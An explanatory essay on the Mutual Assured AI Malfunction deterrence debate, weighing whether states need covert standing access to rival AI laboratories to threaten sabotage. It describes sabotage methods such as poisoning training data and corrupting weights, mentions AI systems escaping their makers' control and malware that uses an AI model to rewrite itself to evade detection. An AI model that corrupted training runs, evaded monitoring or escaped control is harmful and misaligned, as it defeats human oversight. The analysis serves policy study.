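# Standing cyber access and the deterrence of rival superintelligence projects by sabotage

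## What is deterrence by sabotage, and how would it restrain a superintelligence project?

Deterrence by sabotage is a proposed way for states to restrain one another's most dangerous work in artificial intelligence (AI). A state that tried to build an AI powerful enough to dominate the others would face rivals that could corrupt or wreck the project and had warned that they would. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) gave the idea its best-known form, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a condition in which any state that seeks AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name plays on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear power could attack the other without bringing about its own ruin. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive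 of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a data company, when the paper was published.

Much of the sabotage proposed under MAIM would be carried out through computer networks. Breaking into a guarded network can take a long time, so a state that wants to be able to carry out its threat at short notice may need to enter its rival's laboratory networks well before any crisis and remain there undetected. A threat that depends on a hidden intrusion differs in several awkward ways from one that depends on missiles everyone can count, and most of the dispute over MAIM's cyber side is about those differences.

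### The terms

Hendrycks and his co-authors use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. On a Washington Times podcast (2025), Hendrycks described it as "smarter than all people at basically all things." This is a much higher bar than being able to do a good professional's job.

Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) expect a state to reach superintelligence through an intelligence recursion, which means fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design and build their successors, and those build theirs. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) distinguish this from AI-assisted research, where people still run the work and use AI to speed it up. They need the distinction because every large laboratory routinely does AI-assisted research, so a threat against it would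 be a threat against the whole industry. They most want to deter states from having a huge fleet of AIs engineer the next generation by itself.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, is a convenient guide to the vocabulary of deterrence. The essay's author, David Abecassis, is a critic of the proposal. Deterring an action means making it less attractive by attaching a penalty to it. The deterring state draws a red line, a threshold that would provoke a response if crossed. Its threat must be credible, which requires both the technical means to carry it out and the will to do so despite the consequences for itself. The threatened state must also believe that the penalty would outweigh what it hopes to gain.

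A threat can deter by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial persuades the other side that the act will fail, as when a state arms an ally so heavily that an invader would expect to lose. Deterrence by punishment persuades it that the consequences, such as economic sanctions, will outweigh the gains even if the act succeeds. Abecassis classes sabotage of an AI project as denial, since a government that expects its project to be wrecked has less reason to start one. A threat against power, trade or armed forces unrelated to AI is punishment. Citing the literature on deterrence, he adds that strategists often consider denial steadier than punishment and less likely to escalate, though it may not deter at all unless failure is close to certain.

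An intruder can spy on a network, copying information out and leaving the machines working as before, or disrupt it, changing how the machines work or stopping them. Hendrycks and Khoja assign these jobs to different organisations. They say that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI development, and that military cyber commands need little excuse to develop attacks on its data centres, even when the stakes are low. Both jobs begin with gaining access to the network. Standing access is covert access that an intruder maintains over time so as to use it when wanted. A foothold is one particular point of such access, which the defender can find and remove. Pre-positioning is gaining access in advance in order to disrupt a system later.

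### From a lone superintelligence to mutual restraint

The argument for MAIM starts from the claim that rivals have reason to fear a superintelligence project whether or not the state running it can control what it builds. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers might quickly develop weapons that give it stunning advantages in battle, and might even undo nuclear deterrence. They put more weight on pace than on any one weapon, because such a state would keep making breakthroughs faster than anyone else could respond. The state might also lose control of its AIs, since during a recursion they have broad licence to design their successors while human oversight dwindles. That loss of control would endanger the state's allies as much as its enemies.

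Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, doubt that any state would get so far ahead. In their 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they put China about six months behind the United States, with progress coming at a manageable pace. They also thought that a lagging state could probably steal the leader's model, and that states could harden their nuclear forces enough to keep the ability to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead in months is a poor measure once research runs at machine speed, because a recursion could turn a small head start into an enormous gap in capability. A reader who defended the paper in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's essay agreed that neither side would have much incentive for sabotage if both could be confident that the gap would stay small.

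So the premise depends on whether a recursion would stretch a short lead into a long one, which can only be forecast. This uncertainty is less of a problem for the proponents because deterrence depends on what governments believe. They cite the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who have both written that AI-led research could greatly speed up progress, and they argue that no government can rest its security on the hope that such people are wrong. Wildeford and Delaney reply that a government has to be very sure of the danger before it risks a war over it, and that AI capabilities are hard to judge with that much confidence.

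The next premise is that governments that believe this will act on it. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful ends would not reassure Russia. Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), explains that such promises are hard to make credible because the ordinary pressures that hold a state to its word would lose their force once the United States was dominant. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say that other states could regard the pursuit of such dominance as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence.

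Governments today treat training a large AI model as legitimate business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Wildeford and Delaney observe that MAIM can hold only if governments reverse both attitudes. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms follow strategic realities, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is true, but governments accepted the logic of MAD after they had seen nuclear weapons used, and they would have to accept the logic of MAIM before they had seen superintelligence used.

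The third premise is that large AI projects are easy to disable. Hendrycks and Khoja argued in September 2025 that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too big and hot to put underground easily. They also argued that security at most laboratories was lax, and that the supply chains for the best chips were fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but only slowly and by losing ground in the race. The same commenter who defended the paper granted that this premise could weaken over time, because AI projects might come to need less concentrated computing power or become harder to spy on. The commenter thought states should then work to keep their projects mutually vulnerable.

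*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece by the same authors that TIME published in the week of the paper's release, illustrates the conclusion they draw from these premises. In its example, China overtakes the American laboratories and is close to building a superintelligence that can improve itself. The United States would face a threat to its existence whether or not China could control the system, and it might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. China would then have to choose between holding back and pursuing a project that it would probably not be allowed to finish. The reasoning is the same if the two countries trade places or if Russia makes the threat. If every capable state can foresee this outcome, none will try to build a superintelligence.

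Threats of sabotage can also restrain a project without stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect them to have some effect even on a state that keeps racing. If rivals tie their gravest threats to recursion in particular, the state has a reason to prefer less dangerous methods. If it decides to protect itself, it must divert money and time from research. And if it hardens its data centres while refusing to talk, it reveals its intentions, so rivals can plan accordingly. This last effect has a drawback, since the rivals' next steps would presumably be harsher.

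Delaney puts rough numbers on the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone has superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China acts and delays American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. Delaney presents the numbers only as his own guesses. His figure for Chinese action also covers sabotage that takes place, which is slightly different from the hoped-for outcome, because a deterrent that worked perfectly would make sabotage unnecessary.

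### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder ranks hostile acts from mildest to gravest and shows the order in which they would follow one another. Hendrycks and colleagues place the possible moves against an AI project on such a ladder and call the attacks among them "maiming attacks". Sabotage is a plainer word for any act that degrades or disables a project.

Espionage is the lowest level, where an intelligence service finds out what the rival is building and how far along it is. Access to the rival's networks is the obvious way to learn this, though informers can supply some of it and satellites can photograph a construction site.

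Covert sabotage comes next. The project goes wrong with no obvious sign of an attack, and its owners may blame their own engineering. This requires someone on the inside, either an intruder in the network or a disloyal employee, so a state that does it by cyber means needs access to the network.

In an overt cyberattack, the attacker does not hide the sabotage. The attack stops computers, or the services they rely on, and is plainly deliberate. The attacker again needs a way into a network, either the laboratory's own or that of a facility the laboratory depends on.

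A kinetic attack is physical destruction by armed force. It no longer requires network access, but the attacker has to know where the data centre is and be willing to hit it. The next step up is broader hostilities, in which the conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI. A state might well use cyber weapons at that stage, but access to the rival's AI laboratories would hardly matter. In Abecassis's terms, deterrence also shifts from denial to punishment at this step.

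Network access therefore matters for the lower three rungs, which a cautious government would try first. Without it, a government would have few if any options between a warning and a missile strike.

According to Abecassis, an escalation ladder gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the deterring state find out whether mild measures are enough before it tries harsh ones. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the early steps can convey a message when diplomacy has failed to. Delaney's longer list of steps includes killing researchers and ends with nuclear weapons, and he thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

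Theft is hard to place on any of these lists. The commenter who defended the paper suggested that stealing a rival's model weights, the files that contain a trained AI, is arguably a maiming attack because it shrinks the gap between the two states. However, the victim's project keeps running, and only its lead shrinks. An operation that uses only espionage techniques can thus have much the same strategic effect as sabotage.

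### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM suggests a comparison with MAD, and critics have made one. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was among the first responses. It is a commentary on the paper's proposals and their implications for AI policy, written for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, and dated 13 March 2025. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and check MAIM against each, crediting Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr with some of the points.

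| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI, as Wildeford and Delaney judge it |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | The launch of a nuclear weapon | Absent: AI advances in small steps, with no unmistakable event |
| Clear visibility | A state sees missiles coming in time to react | Absent: a state could hide or disperse a project, and outsiders could misjudge even an open one |
| Clear attribution | The victim knows who attacked | Absent: an AI-run attack could imitate another state's methods or have no evident operator |
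| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Very likely | Uncertain: nobody knows which defences advanced AI could break |
| Retaliation succeeds | Very likely | Uncertain: a state can rebuild data centres or move its training elsewhere |
| The weapons stay under control | Warheads are inert and hard to set off without orders | Uncertain: an AI may act for itself and escape its makers |
| Both sides understand the situation | Yes | Absent: governments do not yet think in MAIM's terms |

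By this assessment, MAIM fails four of the tests and may fail the other three. There is a long, separate dispute about what counts as a red line in AI development and whether a rival could cross one in small steps.

Hendrycks and Khoja object to the test itself. MAD works by retaliation: a state suffers a nuclear attack and destroys the attacker in return. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a project because it sees the project as an imminent threat, even if nobody has attacked. They compare this to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM therefore does not depend on retaliation. They say it does not depend on attribution either, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whether or not its owners would ever learn who was responsible. They add that MAD has lasted even though its own assumptions have not fully matched reality in several ways, and that MAIM needs to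 last only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that they can verify.

They are right about the structure of the two doctrines. Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about attribution concern wars fought with AI. The commenter under their essay made the same complaint, that Wildeford and Delaney seemed to read MAIM as "If your AI attacks me, my AI attacks you", when it is about the vulnerability of the projects themselves. Even the worry that an AI may escape control partly supports MAIM, since it is one reason rivals would want to stop the project.

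But visibility and reliability matter more for MAIM than the nuclear comparison would suggest, because MAIM depends on prevention rather than retaliation. A nuclear power can wait until an attack is beyond doubt and still retaliate, whereas a saboteur has to act before the project succeeds, using what it can observe from outside. Its methods must work the first time or leave time for another attempt. The commenter conceded that both problems make MAIM less stable than MAD, but thought them manageable as long as security is terrible and frontier data centres are few. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, is entirely about visibility. It appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that the Center for AI Safety funds and Hendrycks edits. Hendrycks and Khoja's answer to the critics appeared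 there five weeks later.

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses "preemption" loosely to mean stopping a project in advance. In strategic writing, a preemptive strike is one that a state makes because it thinks its rival is about to attack, and a preventive strike is one meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Sabotage of a half-built AI project would usually be preventive in this sense, and the paper's abstract does use the phrase "preventive sabotage".

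### Forecast and recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether *Superintelligence Strategy* was about how states will behave or how they ought to, and they assessed it as a forecast. Delaney later concluded that it argues both that MAIM is the default state of affairs and that governments should try to make it more likely and more stable. The TIME article also combines prediction and advice. It expects MAIM to become the default as nations recognise the possibility, and it urges the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities and watch rival AI programmes more closely. In *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, Varun Krovi, head of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the work "a call to action" and denied that it was a theoretical exercise.

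States might sabotage one another's projects as predicted and end up at war, in which case the forecast would be right but the policy a poor one. The defense of the policy also relies on the forecast. When critics warn of escalation, Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that rivals will be tempted to sabotage each other in any case, and that measures such as agreed escalation ladders and inspections would impose some order on the temptation. This is a good answer if the forecast is sound, but if governments would otherwise have left one another's laboratories alone, advising them to prepare attacks adds a new danger.

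Some support for the forecast comes from people who do not want the policy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda that two of Abecassis's colleagues at MIRI published in May 2025, describes four courses that the world might take. Barnett and Scher favour an internationally agreed halt to frontier AI development. Another of the four, "Threat of Sabotage", is close to MAIM. They write that it "may be a default", because if sabotage is easy enough, states could stall AI progress by using or threatening it, without an international agreement. Precedents include the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear weapon work and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. They note that most of the historical cases come from wartime, and they express considerable uncertainty about how likely or how stable such a regime would be.

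They say deterrence would require each state to be able to detect dangerous work and respond to it within its rival's breakout time, the time the rival would need to advance in secret beyond the level of AI that others will tolerate. If that time is long, a state can wait until it detects dangerous work before looking for a way into the rival's systems. The shorter it is, the more the state depends on what it has already put in place.

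## Does the threat require access to a rival's laboratories before a crisis?

In the chapter that sets out MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues urge states to spy on rival AI projects. Under the heading "Expand the Arsenal of AI Project Cyberattacks", they also urge states to get better at disabling such projects through cyberattacks, so that nobody has to resort to missiles. The methods they suggest include poisoning training data, corrupting a model's weights, disrupting the software that copes with faulty chips, and undermining cooling or power. The chapter does not use the term "standing access" or tell states to keep intruders inside a rival's networks for years.

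They seem to regard the preparation as the easy part. One of their tables of AI policy problems lists preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a "tame" technical problem, and watching rival projects and defining thresholds as "wicked" open-ended ones. The chapter contains no estimate of how long the preparation would take. The need for lasting access is therefore an inference, and it holds only if an attack on a particular laboratory takes a long time to prepare, a dash for superintelligence could finish sooner, and no other threat would deter rivals as well.

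### Why a targeted attack takes time

Saboteurs who want to stop a particular AI project have to get into that project or something it cannot run without, whereas a criminal gang can attack whichever company has left itself open. The saboteurs first have to learn which machines matter, what software they run and who may use them. They then need a way in, through a flaw in the software or a person they can trick. Once inside, they have to stay hidden while they move from the machine they first entered to the ones they want.

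Attackers also have to tailor the effect. Crashing a computer may be fairly simple, but making a months-long training run produce a disappointing model, without the engineers working out why, probably requires understanding the run nearly as well as they do. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that the stages of an attack often depend on earlier ones, and that attackers may have to repeat some of them. For example, they may need reconnaissance to get in, and then more of it to build their tools.

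In *The Subversive Trilemma*, a 2021 study of Russian cyber operations in Ukraine, Maschmeyer argues that at most two of an operation's speed, intensity and control can be high at once. Intensity is how deep and wide the effects go. Control is whether the attackers stay hidden and produce only the effect they intended. Hackers secretly exploit a system that somebody else designed, and they usually fail if the victim finds them. If their method fails, they cannot force a program to do what its logic forbids. Hurrying leaves less time to study the system, so mistakes and discovery become more likely. Doing more damage means entering more systems, or more sensitive ones, which also raises the risk of discovery.

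A state trying to stop a rival's superintelligence project would have to act in time, do enough damage to matter, and avoid accidentally blacking out a nearby city. In an exchange with Jason Healey, who thought Maschmeyer's theory ignored several key factors, Maschmeyer (2022) wrote that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent.

The usual example of a slow and careful operation is Stuxnet, a malicious program that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Maschmeyer cites forensic evidence that it took five years to develop. Jewish Virtual Library's *Nitro Zeus* reports that it destroyed 1,000 centrifuges. Analysts disagree about how long this delayed Iran, which could replace broken machines. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) observes that Stuxnet's makers did not need any particular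 centrifuge to break at any particular time. A saboteur of AI might not have that advantage.

The attacks on Ukraine's power grid had to work at a chosen moment. In December 2015, a hacking group tied to Russian military intelligence cut power to 230,000 people. By Maschmeyer's count, the operation took 19 months from the start of development, and the power companies restored supply within six hours. A second attack, in 2016, aimed at a more intrusive effect, but it took 31 months and the defenders undid it in 75 minutes. These attackers had unusual advantages. They knew the language, Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and many of Ukraine's industrial plants ran on Russian technology. An American team attacking a Chinese laboratory, or a Chinese team attacking an American one, would probably find the work harder.

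Maschmeyer also describes attacks that were prepared faster. In 2014 Ukraine called an election at short notice, which gave hackers about two months to prepare an attack on the election commission's computers. They brought the systems down four days before the vote, but the commission restored service in time from backups the hackers had overlooked. An AI laboratory that keeps saved copies of a model in training could recover in the same way. The NotPetya attack of 2017 took only six months to prepare and did lasting damage by destroying data, but it also hit victims its makers had not intended. A state that did not care whom else it hurt could therefore prepare an attack in much less time than the grid attacks took.

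These figures run from the start of development to the end of the operation, so they include any time the attackers spent waiting for the right moment. A team in a hurry might have struck the grid sooner. In *Cyber Operations Aren't Slow — Our Thinking Is*, Neslony (2026), a retiring US Air Force officer with more than 20 years in offensive cyber operations, blames the delays on the way the United States built its cyber force. Only a few dozen people among thousands can write and adapt tools during an operation, he writes, and senior officials far from the action must approve almost everything. He wants a force that can deliver within 30 minutes, but his examples of quick work are jobs such as locating a hostage. An attack on a guarded AI laboratory belongs with the attacks on Iran's centrifuges and Ukraine's grid, his examples of high-end effects on hardened targets, which he accepts take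 months or years to develop.

The United States has acted as if it needs access to an adversary's networks before a crisis. *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict* (Mazetti and Sanger, 2016) described Nitro Zeus, an American plan to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if nuclear diplomacy failed and war followed. Planning began as early as 2009, according to SC Magazine's *U.S. drew up scenarios for Iran cyberattack in case of military aggression*. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, relayed officials' account that the work at its height involved thousands of people and tens of millions of dollars, and included placing implants in Iranian networks to "prepare the battlefield". The United States shelved the plan after the nuclear deal of 2015. It presumably prepared years ahead because its planners did not expect to have time once a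 war began.

Such preparation lets an attacker act quickly when a crisis comes. In June 2025, four days after Israel began bombing Iran, a cyberattack reportedly erased data at Bank Sepah, which serves Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Bahrami and colleagues attribute the attack to Israel and cite press reports that the attackers had gained deep access to the bank's systems beforehand. By contrast, Lohn notes a suggestion that Russia's cyber offensive was limited when it invaded Ukraine in 2022 because its hackers had too little notice to prepare.

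### The timing condition

Whether slow preparation matters depends on how long the rival's project takes to succeed. Suppose a state has no access to the project when the dangerous work begins. Its threat of cyber sabotage can work only if

detection delay + preparation time < time from a recognisable start to decisive advantage.

The detection delay is how long the state takes to notice that the work has started. The preparation time covers gaining access to the systems, learning how they work and building the attack. The right-hand side is the time from the first event an outsider could in principle recognise, such as the start of an intelligence recursion, until the rival can no longer be stopped.

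In an invented example, a state needs 2 months to notice a recursion and 12 months to prepare an attack, and the recursion takes 6 months to produce a decisive advantage. The attack is ready after 14 months, which is 8 months too late. If the rival's government can work this out, the threat will not deter it.

If the state instead has standing access, its people inside the network notice the recursion after 1 month and need 1 more month to adapt an attack they have already built. Standing access thus shortens both terms on the left, the time to notice and the time to prepare. The table uses the same invented numbers to show how each state would fare against recursions of different lengths.

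| Time to decisive advantage | No prior access (2 + 12 months) | Standing access (1 + 1 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | About 13½ months late | About 1½ months late |
| 6 months | 8 months late | 4 months to spare |
| 2 years | 10 months to spare | 22 months to spare |

Standing access changes the outcome only in the middle row. If the recursion lasts for years, a state that starts without access can still gain it in time. If it lasts two weeks, even a state with people already inside is too late unless it can detect the work and strike within days.

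The condition makes sabotage look easier than it is in some respects. It leaves out the time leaders spend deciding, and it assumes that the attack works and the damage lasts. Lohn observes that defenders may only need to hold attackers off until some data or code is final and can no longer be corrupted. An attack that delays the project by a month may still be worth making, since it gives the saboteur a month to prepare another.

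A state could also gain time by drawing its red line earlier, for instance at the construction of a very large data centre. Satellites can detect the building site, and the project might need years to get from there to a recursion. But the state would then have to break into the laboratory during construction and keep its access until the crisis, so it would still need standing access, though for a shorter period.

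### How long would a recursion last?

The right-hand side of the condition is the hardest to estimate. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days to weeks, too fast for rivals to respond once it has begun. They reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals "plenty of time to disrupt". If a recursion proved too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, they would use inspections and other transparency measures to support earlier red lines.

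The disagreement depends on two unknowns, how much faster the AIs would do research and how much research stands between the start of the recursion and a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a tenfold speedup, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year. At that speed, a decisive advantage five years away at today's pace would take 6 months to reach, and one twenty years away would take 2 years. A hundredfold speedup would cut the five years to about 18 days. Sam Altman's remark about doing a decade's research "in a year, or a month", which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, covers most of this range. Nobody has yet run a full recursion to show how long one takes, and the pace might change partway through if the AIs ran short of computing power or discovered a much better method.

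Hendrycks and Khoja's answer keeps the red line workable if the projections are right, but early access is still needed. "Months to years" includes both the 6-month case and the 2-year case, and a state without access would act far too late in the first. A government could not know in advance which it would face, so a cautious one would plan for the shorter. The proponents' phrase "plenty of time to disrupt" is easiest to defend if the state already has the means of disruption. They appear to assume this, since they expect cyber commands to develop attacks on data centres even when the stakes are low.

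However, a state can begin developing an attack without access to the target's systems. A cyber command can buy the cooling controllers or chip-management software that data centres commonly use, look for flaws in them and store what it finds. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that a state needs only one previously unknown flaw in Slack, the workplace messaging service, or in the iPhone to spy on most AI companies. A stock of such flaws would shorten preparation without any intrusion. It would help least with tailoring the attack, because the details of a particular training run exist only inside the laboratory, and reading the engineers' messages would not by itself give the state control of the machines that train the model.

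### Threats that do not depend on the laboratory's network

A missile strike requires only the target's location and a government willing to order it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would make construction take three to five times longer and could push the total cost into several hundred billion dollars. Physical attack is therefore likely to remain an option for years, and a state could carry it out at short notice. But the threat is hard to believe when the target is a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues call kinetic attacks a last resort and "likely unnecessary", a judgement that depends on the cyber methods working.

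In the preprint *Against racing to AGI* (July 2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider what happens if those methods stop working. They oppose a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field) and treat deterrence as one possible alternative. They expect governments to guard the most important AI projects much better than companies guard their laboratories now. Such projects could also use many AIs to find and fix bugs in their own systems. If the projects came to resist both cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on ballistic threats alone, which they call "dangerously unstable". If one side began hiding its work, for example, a rival might wrongly believe that a data centre was training the most advanced model yet and fire on it.

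They add that only some of this needs to come true. If even one worried state lacked the skill to get in, or could get in but not do enough damage, it would have few choices short of force. This is a good argument that cyber options matter, but it does not show that laboratories will become so secure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report a general belief that AI companies have reached only level 2 or 3 on a security scale that runs to 5, and they doubt that a few months of quick fixes could bring any company to level 4 or 5. Their argument also gives a state a reason to establish access early, while getting in is still comparatively easy, although better defences might later expose the intruders.

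A state could also cut off the supply of chips, which Hendrycks and Khoja consider fragile. This requires no access to a rival's laboratories and could work well against a project that is still buying equipment. But an embargo doesn't affect chips that the rival has already installed, and if a state waits until a recursion begins, the project might already have all the hardware it needs. Few states have much influence over chip supply, so only some of MAIM's possible participants could use this option.

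In the 2025 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues also allow for threats against assets unrelated to AI, which they suggest could deter a project long before it goes online. Trade sanctions or conventional military pressure would require no hidden access. To threaten the rival's power grid or banks by cyber means, a state would have to gain access to those systems in advance, as the United States did in Iran for Nitro Zeus. Lohn thinks states pre-position themselves in critical infrastructure in peacetime partly because offensive campaigns take a long time. The state would then need secret access to services that civilians depend on instead of to a laboratory. Cyberattacks on the power plant or cooling supply that serves a data centre would also require secret access, though the utility company may be less well guarded than the laboratory.

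An insider can do some things that a hacker cannot. Hendrycks and colleagues mention "well-placed or extorted insiders" who could tamper with model weights, training data or chip factories. Someone who already works on the project knows its systems and has permission to use them, so the state has much less to learn and almost nothing to break into. But it has to recruit that person first. Maschmeyer notes that spies, too, have had to take time to learn new languages or skills to infiltrate institutions, though they can also use blackmail to gain access. An insider recruited before the crisis is in effect a form of standing access, and must also be kept secret. A recursion might also reduce what insiders can do, because fewer people would be involved in the work once AIs were running most of it.

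### Could AI systems gain access on demand?

If AI could cut the preparation time from a year to one month, a state without prior access that took 2 months to detect the project would be ready 3 months before the 6-month recursion ended. Lohn writes that an attacker who could attempt an intrusion in days or weeks instead of months would need less lead time and give defenders less warning. He cautions, however, that if any part of a campaign remains slow, the whole campaign does too. For example, an AI might find a software flaw in an hour and then have to wait a month for an engineer to connect the right machine.

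Bahrami and colleagues are more confident. They argue that the limits Maschmeyer found come from how many things a human team can do at once, and that AI can ease them. Most of them work for AI security companies, but the results they cite come from elsewhere. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, up from 37% a year earlier. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found and confirmed more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software. Anthropic also described a Chinese group that used Claude for most stages of a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases.

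AI has sped up both attack and defense. By July 2025 Big Sleep, a Google agent that hunts for software flaws, had found one in the database program SQLite that only attackers knew about and were about to exploit. Detection to repair took 48 hours. In November 2025 Google documented five new families of malware that use AI. One of them, PROMPTFLUX, uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code every hour to evade detection. Bahrami and colleagues write that researchers are demonstrating such abilities in controlled environments, and that several of these abilities are already in live use. They found no complete public example of a strategic cyber campaign run with AI.

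Progress has been rapid, and next year's models may not need the 12 months that a human team does. But a controlled test is a poor guide to how a model would perform against a defended laboratory. An attacker in a simulation can fail and start again. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, three attempts would give nearly two chances in three, but a failed attempt on a real laboratory may alert the staff and close the route. A successful test also does not show that a model could stay hidden for weeks in a network that its owners keep changing, or corrupt an unfamiliar training run in a chosen way. If an AI attacked systems nobody had told it to attack, that would be a failure of control in Maschmeyer's sense. A government trying to send a limited warning to a nuclear-armed rival could not use a weapon that picked its own targets.

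The defender will have AI too, and a project on the verge of superintelligence is likely to have the best. The state that most wants to sabotage it is the one that has fallen behind, so the attacker may have weaker AI than the defender. Lohn shows why the attack might still succeed. Suppose the defending AI finds and closes a million weaknesses while the attacking AI finds only a thousand. The attacker still gets in if even one of its thousand is missing from the defender's million. But if the defending AI finds everything the attacking AI does, the attacker can't get in. It is uncertain which case is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ between ordinary office software, which is widely studied, and the specialised systems that run a training cluster.

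The proposal from Bahrami and colleagues would also rely on standing access, but an AI system would maintain it. The system would watch a target continuously, adapt when the target's configuration changed and keep several ways in open at once, so that a government could produce the effect it wanted on command. In the near term, AI may do more to make such access easier to maintain than to make it unnecessary.

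### Which forms of MAIM need standing access

Covertly corrupting a training run has the greatest need for prior access. The attackers must study the particular run and change it without leaving obvious signs before the model is finished, which seems hard to do from outside in a few months. Prior access is less necessary for an open cyberattack that shuts down a data centre. A state might prepare one after detecting the project if the recursion lasted years, or if AI cut the preparation to weeks. If the recursion took around six months and preparation went at anything like the historical pace, the state would need access beforehand, either to the laboratory or to a supplier of power or cooling.

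A version of MAIM that relies on missiles, embargoes or sanctions does not require access to the rival's laboratory to carry out the threat. But the state must still learn that the dangerous work has started, and if satellites and informers cannot provide that information, it must maintain access for espionage. Establishing that access also completes part of the preparation for an attack.

Proponents could therefore drop standing access and keep some form of deterrence. But unless recursions turn out to be slow or AI makes it possible to break in very quickly, they would lose the cyber options that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend as a way to avoid missile strikes.

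## Can access that must stay secret deter anyone?

A threat can deter a government only if the government knows about it. But a foothold in a laboratory has to stay secret to be useful, because once the laboratory's owners know about it, they can search for it and remove it. A state that relies on standing access to carry out its threat therefore has trouble making the threat.

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, call this the cyber commitment problem. They were writing about the hacking of nuclear command systems, but their argument applies to other targets. Nuclear powers can show off their weapons because knowing about a missile does little to help anyone stop it. The Soviet Union drove its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign attachés and let satellites photograph its bases. But hackers rely on flaws and tricks that their victims haven't noticed. Stuxnet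 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and defenders patched against it within weeks of its discovery.

The "commitment" is a promise that the target cannot credibly make. Japan could not have bargained with the United States by revealing its plan to attack Pearl Harbor, because the Americans could not have credibly promised to leave their fleet there. Similarly, a rival shown proof that intruders were in its network might offer to halt its AI project, then use the proof to remove them and resume work. A vaguer warning would not expose the access, but a state with no access could issue the same warning. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence, so Washington might dismiss a real one. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are far more useful for winning a conflict than for warning an opponent.

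In *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities* (RAND, 2013), Martin Libicki considered the obvious way to prove an ability to carry out a cyberattack, which is to break into the rival's system and leave evidence of the intrusion. He cautioned that getting into a system does not prove an ability to break it. An AI laboratory would have the same doubt, because intruders who can read its staff's messages may not know how to ruin a training run.

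Gartzke and Lindsay allow some exceptions. A reputation for skill may discourage challenges, and they think the exposure of Stuxnet probably helped the United States a little in this way, although US officials never wanted it exposed. Some implants, such as those deep in the hardware, may also be so hard to remove that a state could reveal one and still have time to use it. Suppose a laboratory believes it is two months from a decisive advantage and would need three months to be sure its network was clean. If a rival reveals an implant, the laboratory can stop to search, which causes the delay the rival wanted, or carry on with machines it doesn't trust.

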